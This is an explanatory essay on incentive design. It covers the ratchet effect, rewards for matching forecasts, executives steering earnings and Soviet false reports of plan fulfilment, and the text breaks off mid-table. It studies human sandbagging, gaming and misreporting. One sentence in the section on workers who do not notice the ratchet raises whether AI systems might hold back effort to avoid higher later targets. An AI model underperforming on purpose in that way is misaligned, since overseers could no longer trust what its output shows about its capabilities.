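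Overall, the new goals had no effect on the mix of wine and spirits that people sold. But salespeople reacted in opposite directions depending on how much their supervisor ratcheted goals. With no ratcheting, the estimates imply that a 10% rise in the wine goal relative to the spirits goal would reduce wine sales relative to spirits by 10.4%. With a supervisor who added the whole surplus to the next goal, the same rise would increase relative wine sales by 7.3%, as if people simply followed the goals.

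These estimates are uncertain, partly because the experiment involved only nine supervisors. None of them had a ratcheting rate of zero, so the first figure is an extrapolation. When Brahm and Poblete allowed for the likelihood that salespeople under the same supervisor behave alike, the chance of seeing such a strong pattern if ratcheting made no difference rose from 4% to 14%. Because they measured the mix of products, the experiment cannot show how much ratcheting reduced total sales.

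A reorganisation at the same company let Bojilov and colleagues test whether ratcheting affected total sales, using data on about 320 salespeople. Until August 2016, supervisors in about half of the sales force set goals at their own discretion. CCU then moved their teams to a formula that the other half already used. Salespeople whose supervisors had ratcheted hard now faced less ratcheting, and those with lenient supervisors faced more. Salespeople's sales rose by about 19% more after the switch for each additional standard deviation of ratcheting by their supervisor before it. The researchers found no such pattern in the half that had used the formula all along.

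The researchers estimate that ending supervisors' ratcheting would raise sales by 34% to 39%, but they treat this as an upper limit because no firm could credibly promise never to use past sales to set targets. Even the 19% figure calls for some caution because the reorganisation changed other things too, although the results held up when the researchers controlled for supervisors' accounts of how difficult it had been. Before the reorganisation, sales were not significantly lower under supervisors who ratcheted more, though the researchers had less variation to work with in that period.

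The new formula was itself a ratchet. It set each month's goal at the sum of 25% of sales one month earlier, 15% of sales two months earlier, 10% of sales three months earlier and 50% of sales a year earlier. The weights add up to 100%, so each extra crate sold in a month raises later goals by a total of one crate, spread over four of the next twelve months. Union leaders complained in a 2017 document that the company's goal-setting acted as a "brake on sales".

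Daily sales records from 2017 to 2019 fit their complaint. Compared with days when a salesperson was below 80% of her monthly goal, sales were 8.3% lower when she was between 80% and 90% of it, 18.1% lower just after she had reached it, and 27% lower once she had passed 120%. Her pay kept rising until she reached 125%, so the ceiling on her bonus does not explain why sales fell before that point. Sales may also have fallen because some customers had stocked up earlier in the month.

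### Workers who do not notice the ratchet

Other workers hardly respond to a ratchet. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, ran two large field experiments at a warehouse. In the first, with 1,294 new workers, the firm randomly chose some whose current speed would affect their later targets. The researchers calculated that fully rational workers would slow down by at least 5.5%, but the chosen workers slowed by 0.1%, which is indistinguishable from no change. In the second experiment, with 1,447 workers over ten months, workers slowed by 1%.

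The likely reason is that the workers did not work out how their speed today would affect later bonuses. They did respond to money, since output had risen by 12.5% when the firm first added a bonus with fixed target rates to their hourly pay. But when Abeler and colleagues gave the same workforce an online task with an equally complicated scheme, only 19% mentioned the link between current speed and later bonuses when they described the best way to work. With a simpler scheme, 44% did, and workers held back more.

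This may explain why the results from Chile were so different. Many of CCU's salespeople had years of experience with how their goals changed, but Brahm and Poblete found that those in their first year behaved as if there were no ratchet. About 60% of these newcomers left within a year, so they also had less reason to worry about later goals. An agent that gives no weight to later rewards has no reason to hold back, so it matters whether AI systems give weight to later rewards.

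### Higher targets that are easier to reach

Senior managers presumably understand how their targets move, but it is less clear that good results hurt them. LSE Accounting's *Target Ratcheting* describes a 2014 study by Indjejikian, Matějka, Merchant and Van der Stede of bonus plans at 666 entities. Firms commonly lowered well-performing managers' targets after a miss and were reluctant to raise them after a success. Weaker managers faced the usual ratchet, with targets that rose after a good year but rarely fell after a bad one. But these managers may not be able to hold back results much, since they could lose their jobs if they miss too many targets.

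Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, go further and reject the effect for high-level managers and executives. They argue that common tests can find a ratchet effect where none exists. Researchers have often concluded that managers have a reason to hold back if targets rise after good performance, even though a higher target may not be harder to meet.

Suppose the salesperson sells 100 units against a target of 85 and wins a large new customer, so she now expects to sell 115 next year. Her manager raises her target to 95. She beat this year's target by 15 units and expects to beat next year's by 20, so her good year has left her better off and she had no reason to hide it. A researcher who looks only at the targets would miss this, seeing only that she did well and that her target then rose by ten.

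Matějka and colleagues therefore tested whether managers see their next target as more difficult after a good year, as they should if they lose out by performing well. Using nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, they found strong evidence, like earlier researchers, that targets rose after good performance. But managers who had done well found their next targets easier, especially when they had more private information about future results and when long-term commitments were more credible.

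Kim and colleagues explain this by arguing that managers reveal good news only if they gain by it, the same argument that justifies some slack in budgets. A board can raise a chief executive's target by less than her good news warrants, which leaves her with a higher expected bonus. In the two-year example, this means that λ is small enough, or the board generous enough in other ways, that she does better by revealing what she can do.

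This is a strong reason not to treat rising targets as proof of the ratchet effect, but it doesn't refute the other evidence, because the tree planters and the Chinese participants actually cut their output. The survey also measures difficulty as managers perceive it, and a good year may make people more confident. Its average can also combine different kinds of good year. A manager who wins a lasting new customer may find her next target easier, while one who gets the same result through exhausting overtime may find it harder, and only the second manager would have reason to hold back.

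### Promising to leave the target alone

The most direct remedy is for the principal to promise not to raise the agent's target in response to good results. In the two-year example, if the manager could convince the salesperson that her target would stay at 85, she would sell 100 units in the first year instead of 95. Freixas and colleagues show that a planner is never worse off if he can commit in advance, because he could always commit to what he would have done anyway.

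They also explain why planners seldom do it. The planner can change the pay terms whenever he likes, so directors may not believe his promises, and his successor may not feel bound by them. Setting terms years ahead for many enterprises also takes a lot of work, and he would have to specify how the terms should change with everything he might learn in the meantime.

A target that never changes can also become too easy. If a new housing estate doubles demand in the salesperson's territory, she earns a large bonus for little effort under a permanent target of 85. Freixas and colleagues cite a 1979 paper in which Holmström showed that a procedure for revising targets is better than a fixed scheme, even allowing for the ratchet effect. The principal may therefore do better to commit to a rule for revising targets than to the targets themselves. Matějka's study assumes that firms can commit to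 such a rule but not to specific targets, according to an earlier summary in LMU Munich School of Management's *Accounting Research Workshop (ARW)* (2021).

CCU's formula shows both the value and the limits of such a rule. Employees had good reason to believe in it because it was in their labour contracts and the company had used the same contracts elsewhere for years. Sales adjusted within about a month. But the formula was based entirely on each salesperson's own past sales, so she knew that selling more would raise her later goals. A rule can remove the reason to hold back only if it relies on something she does not control.

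### Setting targets from colleagues' results

The manager can set targets using the results of people in similar jobs. Suppose the manager raises the salesperson's target by half of the average surplus among ten salespeople, including her. An extra sale by her raises the average by a tenth of a unit and her next target by a twentieth, which costs her only 50 cents. She would sell 99 units in the first year, almost as many as with a fixed target. If demand rises everywhere, the average rises too, so the manager can still adjust her target to match.

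Aranda, Arellano and Dávila studied this approach at a retail travel company with 376 branches in 18 regions over five years. IESE's *The Tao of target setting* (2015) says the branches were easy to compare because they sold the same products, were similar in size and used similar marketing. If one branch did well while the others did not, its supervisor could suspect that the staff had made an unusual effort they could not keep up. If all the branches improved, the gain was more likely to last. The researchers conclude that targets based on comparable branches work better than those based only on a branch's own history.

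A study by Casas-Arce, Holzhacker, Mahlendorf and Matějka offers more direct evidence on effort. *Year-end slacker or year-round performer?* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2018) reports the study's finding that managers with closely comparable peers kept up their performance through the fourth quarter. These managers had less to gain by slowing down because their evaluations gave more weight to their peers' past performance than to their own. Mahlendorf and Matějka also co-wrote the study that rejects the ratchet effect for senior managers. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on how firms set targets.

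The remedy requires comparable peers. A salesperson in a mountain region may have no useful counterpart in the capital, and a target based on the wrong colleagues will be unfairly high or low. Peers can also agree to hold back together. Bojilov and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Cardella and Depew in which participants restricted their output when the experimenters measured it individually. When the experimenters measured the group's total output, participants held back only if they could communicate, as CCU's salespeople could when they met every morning.

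### Trusting a manager not to take the whole gain

A manager who lacks good peer data and cannot make an enforceable promise may still be able to persuade his staff that he will be fair. Strategic Finance's *Reversing the ratchet effect* describes an accounting team that could close the month's books in ten hours. If they do it once, ten hours may become the new target, leaving them no spare time when something goes wrong. They will be more willing to finish early if they trust their manager to treat it as an exceptional month.

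Bol and Lill (2015) describe an implicit bargain in which the superior lets employees keep some of the benefit of unusual effort or luck. They found that past performance had a weight of roughly 27% in new targets where trust was high and 60% where it was low. In the two-year example, the salesperson would sell 97 units in the first year if her manager added 27% of her surplus to the next target, and 94 if he added 60%. They also found that employees restricted their output less when trust was high, or when the superior had good information about why results had changed.

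It is hard to know how much of this a firm could achieve by trying to build trust. A manager who has raised targets gently will have earned more trust, so gentle revisions may cause trust as well as result from it. Trust can also disappear when the manager leaves. About 45% of the CCU salespeople whom Bojilov and colleagues studied changed supervisors in a typical year. Their sales varied with how strongly their current supervisor ratcheted, and earlier supervisors' habits did not help explain them. A new manager may therefore be able to win people over fairly quickly, but a fair predecessor will not make them work harder for him.

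## Making the result match the forecast

A salesperson who trusts her manager not to raise her target may still hold back sales if he rewards her for forecasting accurately, because selling more than she forecast would cost her money that quarter.

### A reward for accuracy alone

A simple matching reward has the formula

pay = *B* − *k*|*y* − *f*|

where *f* is the forecast, *y* is the result, *B* is the full bonus and *k* is the penalty for each unit by which the result misses the forecast in either direction. In the salesperson's case, *B* is $1,000 and *k* is $20.

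Suppose she controls her sales completely. She can then forecast exactly the number she intends to sell and avoid the penalty. She earns $1,000 whether she forecasts and sells 100 units or 40. If *c*(*y*) is the effort of selling *y* units, measured in dollars, she is left with *B* − *c*(*y*), so she does best at the sales level that takes the least effort. Doubling the bonus or the penalty would not increase her sales.

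In the two-year example, she could sell 90 units at her ordinary pace, and a bonus of $10 a unit was enough to get her to sell 100. If she were rewarded for matching her forecast, she would forecast 90 or fewer and stop selling when she reached that number.

The formula does give her a strong incentive to reach her forecast once she has submitted it. If she has forecast 90 and is heading for 85, each extra sale saves her $20, so she will make any sale whose effort she values at less than that. At 90 the incentive reverses, and the next sale costs her $20 on top of the effort. If her manager set the figure at 100, the same formula would get her to 100, but she sets the figure herself and so chooses where the incentive reverses. The Soviet bonus formula that Weitzman analysed addresses this by also paying more for a higher forecast.

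She forecasts even less when the market is uncertain. She predicts only what she can sell in the weakest market, and stops selling once she reaches that number. In the earlier example, where the market might take 80, 100 or 120 units, the firm lost a fifth of the sales it could have expected. If the market might take 50, 100 or 150, the firm would lose half.

### Giving up sales to be predictable

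She cannot always undo good luck by stopping early. Suppose she has to choose a sales plan at the start of the quarter and then accept whatever orders come in. She can look after her steady accounts, or spend most of her time on one large customer who may not buy. Each plan has two equally likely results.

| | Steady accounts | One large customer |
|---|---|---|
| Possible sales | 88 or 92 | 80 or 130 |
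| Average sales | 90 | 105 |
| Forecast | 90 | 105 |
| Average miss | 2 | 25 |
| Average pay | $960 | $500 |

She chooses the steady accounts, which earn her $460 more on average, and the firm gives up an average of 15 sales. She does this because the penalty lowers her average pay when sales are uncertain. Dislike of risk plays no part, since the comparison assumes that she cares only about her average pay.

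More generally, her average pay is *B* minus *k* times her average miss. She minimises the average miss by forecasting the median, the level that her sales are as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Her average miss then depends only on how widely her sales vary around the median. Because their average level does not affect her pay, she would accept any fall in average sales in return for a slightly narrower spread. If her manager penalised the square of the miss instead, she would forecast the mean and lose money in proportion to the variance, so she would still accept lower average sales for a narrower spread.

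He could add a commission to make her care about how much she sells, but it would have to be larger than the penalty for missing the forecast by one unit. The customer who may not buy brings in 15 more sales on average but costs her $460 in penalties, so she would need a commission of about $31 a unit to take the chance.

### The tools of steering

Suppose the salesperson has forecast 100 units and the quarter is nearly over. If she is on track to sell 92 or 108, she stands to lose $160, and she has several ways to make her sales match the forecast.

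| What she does | Sales this quarter | Effect on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Calls more customers | Up by 8 | Gains eight sales |
| Persuades customers to order early | Up by 8 | Starts next quarter eight sales down |
| Offers a discount for ordering early | Up by 8 | Starts next quarter eight sales down and earns less on each |
| Stops calling customers | Down by 8 | Loses eight sales |
| Holds orders until next quarter | Down by 8 | Receives the money later and may lose impatient customers |

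The firm welcomes the extra calls, but the discount can cost it far more than she gains. If each unit sells for $1,000, a 10% discount on eight units costs the firm $800 and saves her $160.

A manager who has forecast profit instead of sales can also postpone useful spending. If she is $1 million short, she can put off $1 million of maintenance and report the profit she forecast. The saving appears at once, while breakdowns from the delayed maintenance may come after she has changed jobs. If none of these methods is enough, she may misreport the result.

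An observer who sees only this quarter's total cannot tell extra effort from early orders. The next quarter's sales can help, because early orders reduce them and extra effort does not. Discounts show up in prices, but the firm still has to work out whether the customer would have bought later at full price.

### Moving deals to a better-paid quarter

Researchers have mostly studied quotas and rising commission rates, not rewards purely for matching a forecast. Their evidence shows how far salespeople can shift results when timing affects their pay.

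Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading vendor of enterprise software, the large systems companies use to run their operations. The vendor's commission rate rose with a salesperson's sales in the quarter, so she could earn more by closing several deals in the same quarter than by spreading them out. Larkin's *Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star* gives an example of such a plan, apparently from the same company. A $250,000 sale earns a 2% commission, or $5,000, if it is the salesperson's only sale in the quarter, but 24%, or $60,000, if she has already sold more than $6 million.

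The data covered close to 8,000 deals, averaging around $350,000, by 412 salespeople over seven years, according to *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014). For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later. He then estimated how much extra discount she gave to close it in the quarter that suited her. These discounts cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013) reports that this was about as much as the vendor paid in commissions, and that 75% of sales took place on the last day of the quarter.

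Larkin's checks showed that the pattern did not come from the company deliberately charging some customers less than others. A reader of Kwak's article who had spent 25 years in the industry blamed managers chasing quarterly figures more than salespeople chasing commissions. Pressure to meet quarterly figures probably contributes to discounts at the end of a quarter, but it would not by itself explain why prices were lower in the quarters when an individual salesperson stood to gain by closing the deal.

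Salespeople at the vendor also timed deals to win recognition. Each year the company admitted the top 10% to a club whose members got a short holiday and a gold star on their business cards. Near the end of the year, some salespeople had to choose between closing a deal in time to count towards the club and delaying it to earn a higher commission. Larkin estimated from these choices that the average salesperson valued membership at about $27,000. So if a firm stopped paying for accurate forecasts but publicly praised accurate forecasters, workers might still steer their results to match their forecasts.

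### When bonuses mainly raise effort

Salespeople at a different company, a large manufacturer of office equipment, seem to have changed the timing of very few orders. *Effort or timing* (Steenburgh, 2008) analysed 50,106 monthly sales records from 2,570 salespeople there between 1999 and 2001. The company paid commissions, a lump-sum bonus for each of the first three quarters in which a salesperson reached the quota, and a larger bonus for reaching the annual quota.

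Steenburgh expected salespeople just short of a quota to bring orders forward, and those who had already reached it or had no chance of reaching it to delay orders. He therefore looked for a rise or fall in sales at the end of a bonus period, followed by the opposite change a month later. To account for customers' own buying habits, he used the sales of independent dealers who had no reason to concentrate them at the end of a quarter.

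In December, the last month of the bonus year, salespeople brought in an average of about $62,000 more than usual. In January they brought in about $6,300 less than usual, a fall that was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, the fall means that about 10% of the December increase was sales moved forward from January. Steenburgh attributes the rest to effort.

The calculation depends heavily on records for individuals. Using company-level data, Oyer found in 1998 that sales in the computer industry rose by 5.3% at the end of the financial year and fell by 6.4% at the start of the next, which looks like people moving orders. Steenburgh got a similar pattern when he averaged his own data across each sales force and looked only at the end of the year. Once he allowed for the quarterly bonuses, the January fall was 41% as large as the December rise, and it shrank to 10% when he compared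 each salesperson's sales with their usual level. Company averages can also hide steering, because orders that some people bring forward may cancel out those that others delay.

Steenburgh's test could have missed orders that salespeople brought forward from February or March, because he looked for a fall in sales only in the first month after each bonus period. Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir (2013), in *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?*, also found no sign that sales moved between quarters, but they used records of 348 salespeople over the same years from what seems to be the same company, so this is not independent confirmation.

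### Why the two companies differed

The software salespeople had much more to gain from timing than the office-equipment salespeople did. A well-timed deal could raise their commission on a $250,000 sale by $55,000. Chung and colleagues report that the office-equipment company paid a bonus of $1,500 for meeting a quarterly quota and $4,000 for meeting the annual one, while the basic commission stayed at 1.5%.

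They also had more freedom to adjust their results. According to Larkin, any of them could give a 20% discount without approval, and a sale usually took one to two years, which left time to change when it closed. Office equipment customers seem to have bought when their own budgets allowed, since even the independent dealers sold more at the end of each quarter. A salesperson who tried to move an order might therefore have lost it. Her manager also met her at least once a month to discuss every prospective customer, and often knew the customers personally.

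The studies also measured different things. Larkin estimated how much the software company lost by selling at lower prices, while Steenburgh looked for sales that had moved from one month to another. As Kwak notes, the commission plan may have made the software salespeople work hard enough to repay its cost. Both results could therefore be right. A firm that wants to know whether its own bonuses cause steering should ask how much its staff gain by shifting the timing of their results and how easily they can do it.

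How a firm presents a bonus may also affect gaming. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2020) reports an experiment at 294 car dealerships. Dealers were randomly assigned to receive their bonuses either after reaching a target or in advance, with the money taken back if they missed it. Paying in advance made results worse, partly because it strengthened the incentive to game. A matching reward also starts from a full bonus and takes money away for every miss, so a firm that uses one should watch for the same problem.

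### Company executives and their own forecasts

Executives of listed companies come closest to being rewarded for matching a forecast. Many publish a forecast of their company's earnings, known as guidance, and then run the company that has to produce those earnings. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20. About 81% of the companies surveyed gave stock analysts some guidance.

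In the interviews, finance chiefs said investors punished companies severely for missing expectations but gave them little reward for beating expectations by a wide margin. A company that missed its own guidance looked worse than one that missed an outside forecast, because its managers seemed unable to control or predict their own business. Most of the finance chiefs therefore guided analysts to a number below their internal target. Several preferred to beat the guidance only slightly, partly because a large surprise would raise expectations for the next quarter.

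In the survey, executives said what their companies might do, within accounting rules, if they were about to miss an earnings target. The most popular choice, at 79.9%, was cutting spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance. More than half (55.3%) would delay a new project even if that meant a small loss in value, and 39.1% would offer customers incentives to buy before the quarter ended. Only 7.9% would change accounting assumptions. One finance chief explained that auditors can question a company's accounting but cannot easily challenge ordinary business decisions. The survey also followed the Enron scandal, so executives may have been more willing to admit to cutting research than to adjusting the accounts.

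Graham and colleagues also asked executives about a project that would return 16% a year at a company whose cost of capital was 12%. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share, and the project would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average if the company would still earn $1.90 with the project, and at 59% if it would earn $1.80.

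The difference was larger at companies that gave a lot of guidance. The chance of accepting the project fell from about 79% to 56% at those companies, and from 81% to 64% at companies that gave little or none. Guidance may have made executives more reluctant to miss, or executives who already worried about missing may have given more guidance.

Executives were also willing to give up value for predictability, as the salesperson was when she chose the steady accounts. About 78% said they would do so to avoid uneven earnings, though most of them would give up only a little. One company made an unexpected gain of $400 million from a sale and bought financial contracts that spread the gain over ten quarters, at $40 million per quarter. The contracts cost money and didn't improve the business.

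These answers describe what executives said they would do, and only about one in ten of those approached took part. The targets included analysts' forecasts and the previous year's earnings as well as the company's own guidance. Even so, executives had little reason to exaggerate their willingness to waste shareholders' money. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) argue in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* that companies destroy more value by striving to hit earnings targets than investors lost in the best-known fraud cases of the time.

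### Does publishing a forecast make steering worse?

The evidence from company accounts is less consistent than the evidence from the survey. Researchers often study accruals, the part of profit that does not come from cash received or paid during the period, such as sales on credit. They estimate what a company's accruals would normally be and treat the remainder as a possible sign that managers have adjusted the figures. In 1999 Kasznik found unusually high accruals at companies whose earnings fell below their own annual forecasts, as Call, Chen and colleagues (2013) report in *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management*. Kasznik thought that managers feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations if they missed their forecasts. The finding is evidence that managers adjusted the accounts towards the forecast, but it does not show that they changed how they ran the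 business.

Call and colleagues studied forecasts of quarterly earnings instead. They matched companies that issued such forecasts with similar companies that did not, and found that the forecasting companies had smaller unusual accruals in both directions. Companies that issued forecasts regularly also had smaller unusual accruals than those that issued them less often. They found no difference between companies that issued only annual forecasts and similar companies that issued none. Kasznik's result may therefore hold mainly for companies in danger of missing their forecasts, an effect that would not show up clearly in an average across all companies.

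The evidence on real business decisions is mixed. Call and colleagues also looked for unusual cash flows, production costs and discretionary spending, and found fewer signs of manipulation at companies that gave guidance. But they cite a 2008 study by Cheng, Subramanyam and Zhang, in which companies that gave guidance frequently spent significantly less on research and development than those that gave it occasionally. Frequent forecasters may cut research to meet their forecasts, or companies that do little research may have steadier earnings and so find it easier to issue forecasts.

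Executives who give guidance may also have less need to steer results toward the forecast, because they can adjust the forecast instead. If analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share and the company is heading for $1.85, its finance chief can guide them down before the quarter ends. This gives investors better information if $1.85 is an honest estimate. But a finance chief who privately expects $1.90 could give the same guidance, and it would mislead investors even if the accounts were accurate.

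### When hitting the forecast is worth the cost

A defender of matching rewards can argue that hitting a forecast helps everyone who plans around it. The factory in Chen's model saves money when sales match the forecast. In the survey, 66.2% of executives said that smooth earnings assure customers and suppliers that the business is stable. This is a good argument for accuracy, but it does not justify every sacrifice made to achieve it.

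In the example of the salesperson's two plans, the large customer brings in 15 more sales on average but increases the average miss by 23 units. If the firm earns $50 on each unit before counting the cost of misses, the extra sales are worth $750. If each unit of miss costs the factory $10, the extra misses cost $230, and the firm should want her to pursue the large customer. At $40 per unit, they cost $920, and the firm should prefer the steady accounts. The two plans are worth the same to the firm at about $33 per unit. A salesperson on a matching reward chooses the steady accounts whatever the misses cost.

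A reward for matching the forecast is most likely to do more good than harm when other people have to commit themselves in advance and have little use for a surplus. It could work well for Weitzman's factories, which depend on each other's output, if planners knew enough to set the level themselves. It makes much less sense for a product that the firm can store cheaply and sell later.

How workers meet their forecasts also matters. A salesperson who works harder to meet her forecast gives the factory a reliable figure and the firm more sales. If she instead brings orders forward, this quarter's total matches the forecast, but the factory faces a rush now and a lull afterwards.

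Smooth earnings are a weaker case, because making the reported number more predictable doesn't necessarily make the business more predictable. Only 24.3% of the executives surveyed said that smooth earnings clarify a company's true performance. *Study finds net benefits of properly done management forecasts of earnings* lists benefits of publishing forecasts that relate to share returns, analysts and litigation. But investors can get those benefits from an honest forecast even if the company doesn't cancel a good project to meet it.

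The firm can often get much of the planning benefit by asking for an updated forecast. If the salesperson forecast 80 and learns halfway through the quarter that she could sell 120, she could tell the factory and keep selling. But if the firm rewards her for matching her original forecast, she has a reason to keep quiet and stop at 80. If her manager scores only her latest forecast, she can wait until the last week and submit a nearly perfect number that comes too late for the factory to use. He therefore has to base the deadline for updates on when the factory needs the number, and accept that she may have a reason to steer her sales toward her forecast after that.

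## False reports of plan fulfilment in the Soviet Union

A Soviet factory director also had to match his results to a number he had helped set. At the end of each month, he reported how much of the output plan his factory had fulfilled. If ordinary work was not enough, he could change the timing or quality of what he produced, or lie in his report.

### What a director lost by missing the plan

In the planning system described in *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), the Politburo, the committee that led the Communist Party, set the main priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for each ministry and region, and ministries and local authorities divided the quotas among factories, farms and offices. A factory's quota was usually a value in roubles at fixed prices, and a farm's was a weight or volume of food. The rewards and reputations of most officials and managers depended on the ratio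 of output to plan.

Harrison takes his figures for the monthly bonus from the economist Joseph Berliner, who interviewed former Soviet managers for a 1957 book. A director whose factory fell one percentage point short lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of his basic salary, and in some cases as much as 200%. For example, a director earning 1,000 roubles a month plus a bonus of 400 for fulfilling the plan would lose the full 400 if his factory reached only 99%, even if the missing 1% of output hardly mattered to the economy. The rest of his management team shared in the gains, and repeated failure could damage his career.

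Harrison compares this with a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey of firms in more than 50 countries. Accounting fraud was reported by 6.6% of firms that gave senior executives no performance-related pay, and by 15.5% of firms where such pay made up more than half of their total pay. Firms that pay large bonuses may differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that the Soviet problem was not unique to communism.

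A director could also miss the plan through no fault of his own. Belova's *Economic Crime and Punishment* describes an honest director whose ministry allots him too little material, or allots enough but it fails to arrive. His superiors tell him to make do, and the law forbids him to buy more elsewhere. To fulfil the plan, he breaks the law several times. He sends agents to press his suppliers, manipulates his budget to pay the agents, and trades some of his output for what he needs.

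### From easy plans to invented output

A factory director's best protection was an easy plan. Belova studied investigations from the 1930s by the Party Control Commission, which disciplined party members, and found that the most common type of falsification was understating a factory's capacity. One director had reported less than half of what his factory could make, and then easily beat the plan. The commission gave him its mildest penalty and noted in his favour that he could deliver 50% more than planned, even though his lie had lowered the plan.

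Bargaining was slow and did not always work, and planners could raise a quota without warning. Many factories therefore ended each month in a rush, which Russians called storming. Materials arrived late, so workers had little to do at first. Near the deadline they worked overtime with whatever materials and tools they could find, and quality suffered. Then they slowed down to recover, and the cycle began again. Housing construction followed a similar cycle each year. In Chelyabinsk, builders finished more than half of the 1960 plan in December. In the last days of the year, city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks that lacked such things as floors, plaster, water, heating and, in some cases, a roof.

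A director who was still short of the plan at the end of the month could count output from the first days of the next one. Berliner's interviewees said that managers did this often. *The Validity of Soviet Economic Statistics*, a declassified CIA article by Allen, reports that nobody was likely to object if a director borrowed about 1% of the next month's expected output, as long as he made up the difference.

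A director can cover one bad month by borrowing from the next month's output, but this does not work if his plan is always too high. Suppose his monthly quota is 100 tractors and he makes 98. He reports 100 and owes two. If he makes 102 the next month, he makes up the shortfall. If he keeps making 98, he has to borrow four that month and six the month after, and by the end of a year he owes 24.

A director could also report output that did not exist and never would. Russians called this *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Berliner's interviewees said that inventing figures was a serious crime and that few people risked it. Those who did seldom claimed much more than the plan required. In 16 cases where Harrison found the reported percentage of plan fulfilment, the median was 100.9% and none was below 100%. A bigger lie would have been harder to support and might have led planners to raise the next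 quota (the ratchet effect).

### Why a lie needed accomplices

A false report of output usually left someone waiting for the missing goods. Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, gives the example of a steelworks that claims to have made 100 tons but delivers 70. The state purchaser is 30 tons short, and so are the factories further down the line, which need the steel to fulfil their own plans. Any of them could expose the lie, so the steelworks has to persuade the purchaser to sign for 100 tons.

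The purchaser might agree because he hoped to get the missing steel the following month, or because he feared that the steelworks would treat him even worse if he refused. He could not easily switch to another supplier. But whether he could wait depended on his own plan, and he might no longer be able to if his superiors raised it.

A factory director's superiors often had their own reasons to help with false reports. In August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk told Moscow that it had fulfilled the month's plan, though it did not finish the work until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44% of September's plan to complete. The provincial party secretary, whose reputation also depended on the factory, told the director to catch up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3% of the plan, but it did not finish until 15 October. By then it had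 won third prize in a national competition between factories. Harrison thinks that the prize probably exposed the fraud, because the workers knew they had not earned it and began to grumble.

In farming, buyers and sellers sometimes invented transactions together. In November 1960 western Ukraine was 147,000 tons short of a plan to send 607,000 tons of potatoes to the industrial east. Ukraine's government allowed farms to fulfil the plan with certificates for potatoes they would deliver in spring. Officials in the Ovruch district issued certificates for 2,000 tons, and the state buyer paid the farms 340 roubles a ton. If the farms failed to deliver, they would owe the retail price of 700 roubles a ton.

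No potatoes arrived in spring, and the farms paid, losing 720,000 roubles. People in eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes. The records still showed that the farms had met their plan and that the buyer had bought and resold 2,000 tons at the usual profit. Neither the farms nor the buyer had any reason to complain to the planners, because the arrangement let both fulfil their plans.

### The trials of 1946 and the party's own files

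On 16 July 1946 the Soviet government issued a secret decree against pripiski, or false reports of plan fulfilment. The decree criticised prosecutors and courts for being too lenient. Courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947. Prosecutors charged 249 people in the first four months, and the courts convicted 242 of them. Most went to prison, and four were sentenced to death. The campaign was small for a country with tens of thousands of farms and factories. By comparison, a drive against bribery that began the same year led to more than 5,000 sentences in 1947.

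Harrison analysed summaries of 59 of these trials. He also used the files of the Party Control Commission, which investigated 101 complaints of plan fraud committed between 1943 and 1962 and considered 88 of them proven.

| | Trials | Proven party investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 59 | 88 |
| Average number of people accused | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Most people involved in one case | 12 | 76 |
| Average fraud as a share of the plan | 25% | 22% |
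| Median loss to the state, in roubles | 20,000 | 329,000 |
| Average loss to the state, in roubles | 124,000 | 1,675,000 |

The people involved gained an average of about 80,000 roubles per trial and 171,000 per party investigation, mostly in unearned bonuses, which was less than the state lost. For comparison, the average public employee earned about 570 roubles a month in 1946 and 1,000 in 1961.

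These frauds were not typical, since officials probably chose serious cases to send to Moscow. Many files also do not give the size of the fraud, and only ten trials and 29 investigations give it as a share of the plan. The figures show how large the frauds could be, but a director who rounded 99% up to 100% would rarely have appeared in either set of files.

In four out of five proven cases, the party gave offenders nothing worse than a transfer to another post, and many got only a reprimand. Investigators considered prosecution in about one case in seven. Harrison found no relationship between the penalty and the size of the fraud or the number of people involved.

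The courts punished collusion. Harrison estimates that each additional defendant added about five months to the average prison sentence in a trial and more than a year to the longest one. He tries to account for the size of the fraud, but most trial summaries omit at least one measure of it, so some of the extra prison time may have been for larger frauds.

### Riazan's three plans

The most famous case began with a pledge that was far too high. In 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted the country to catch up with the United States in meat, which required roughly tripling production. Riazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow, delivered 48,400 tons that year, and in late December its party conference pledged 75,000 tons for 1959. According to *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013), an official arrived from Moscow three days after Khrushchev heard the news and asked the region to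 double its pledge to 150,000 tons, three times its annual plan. The official said the request came from Khrushchev, and Aleksei Larionov, the region's party leader, agreed.

This was the opposite of sandbagging. Larionov gained from the promise itself, whereas a factory director gained by reaching his plan. Within days, *Pravda*, the party newspaper, printed the pledge on its front page, and Khrushchev visited in February to praise it, long before anyone could count the meat. But Larionov did not choose the figure alone, and telling Khrushchev that it was impossible would have been risky.

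Khrushchev had also judged Larionov on a false record. Khrushchev turned to Riazan partly because it had apparently tripled its milk production in five years, but officials later admitted that cheating over milk had been common since the mid-1950s.

By October 1959 the region did not have enough cattle to keep the promise. Larionov set up a commission that took animals from farms and households, sometimes telephoning district leaders in the middle of the night to demand hundreds of tons by morning. His deputy warned that handing over young and underweight cattle would destroy the region's reserves, but Larionov answered that they had given their word. In December Riazan announced that it had delivered 150,000 tons. Investigators later traced the sources of that figure.

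| Source of the reported meat | Tons |
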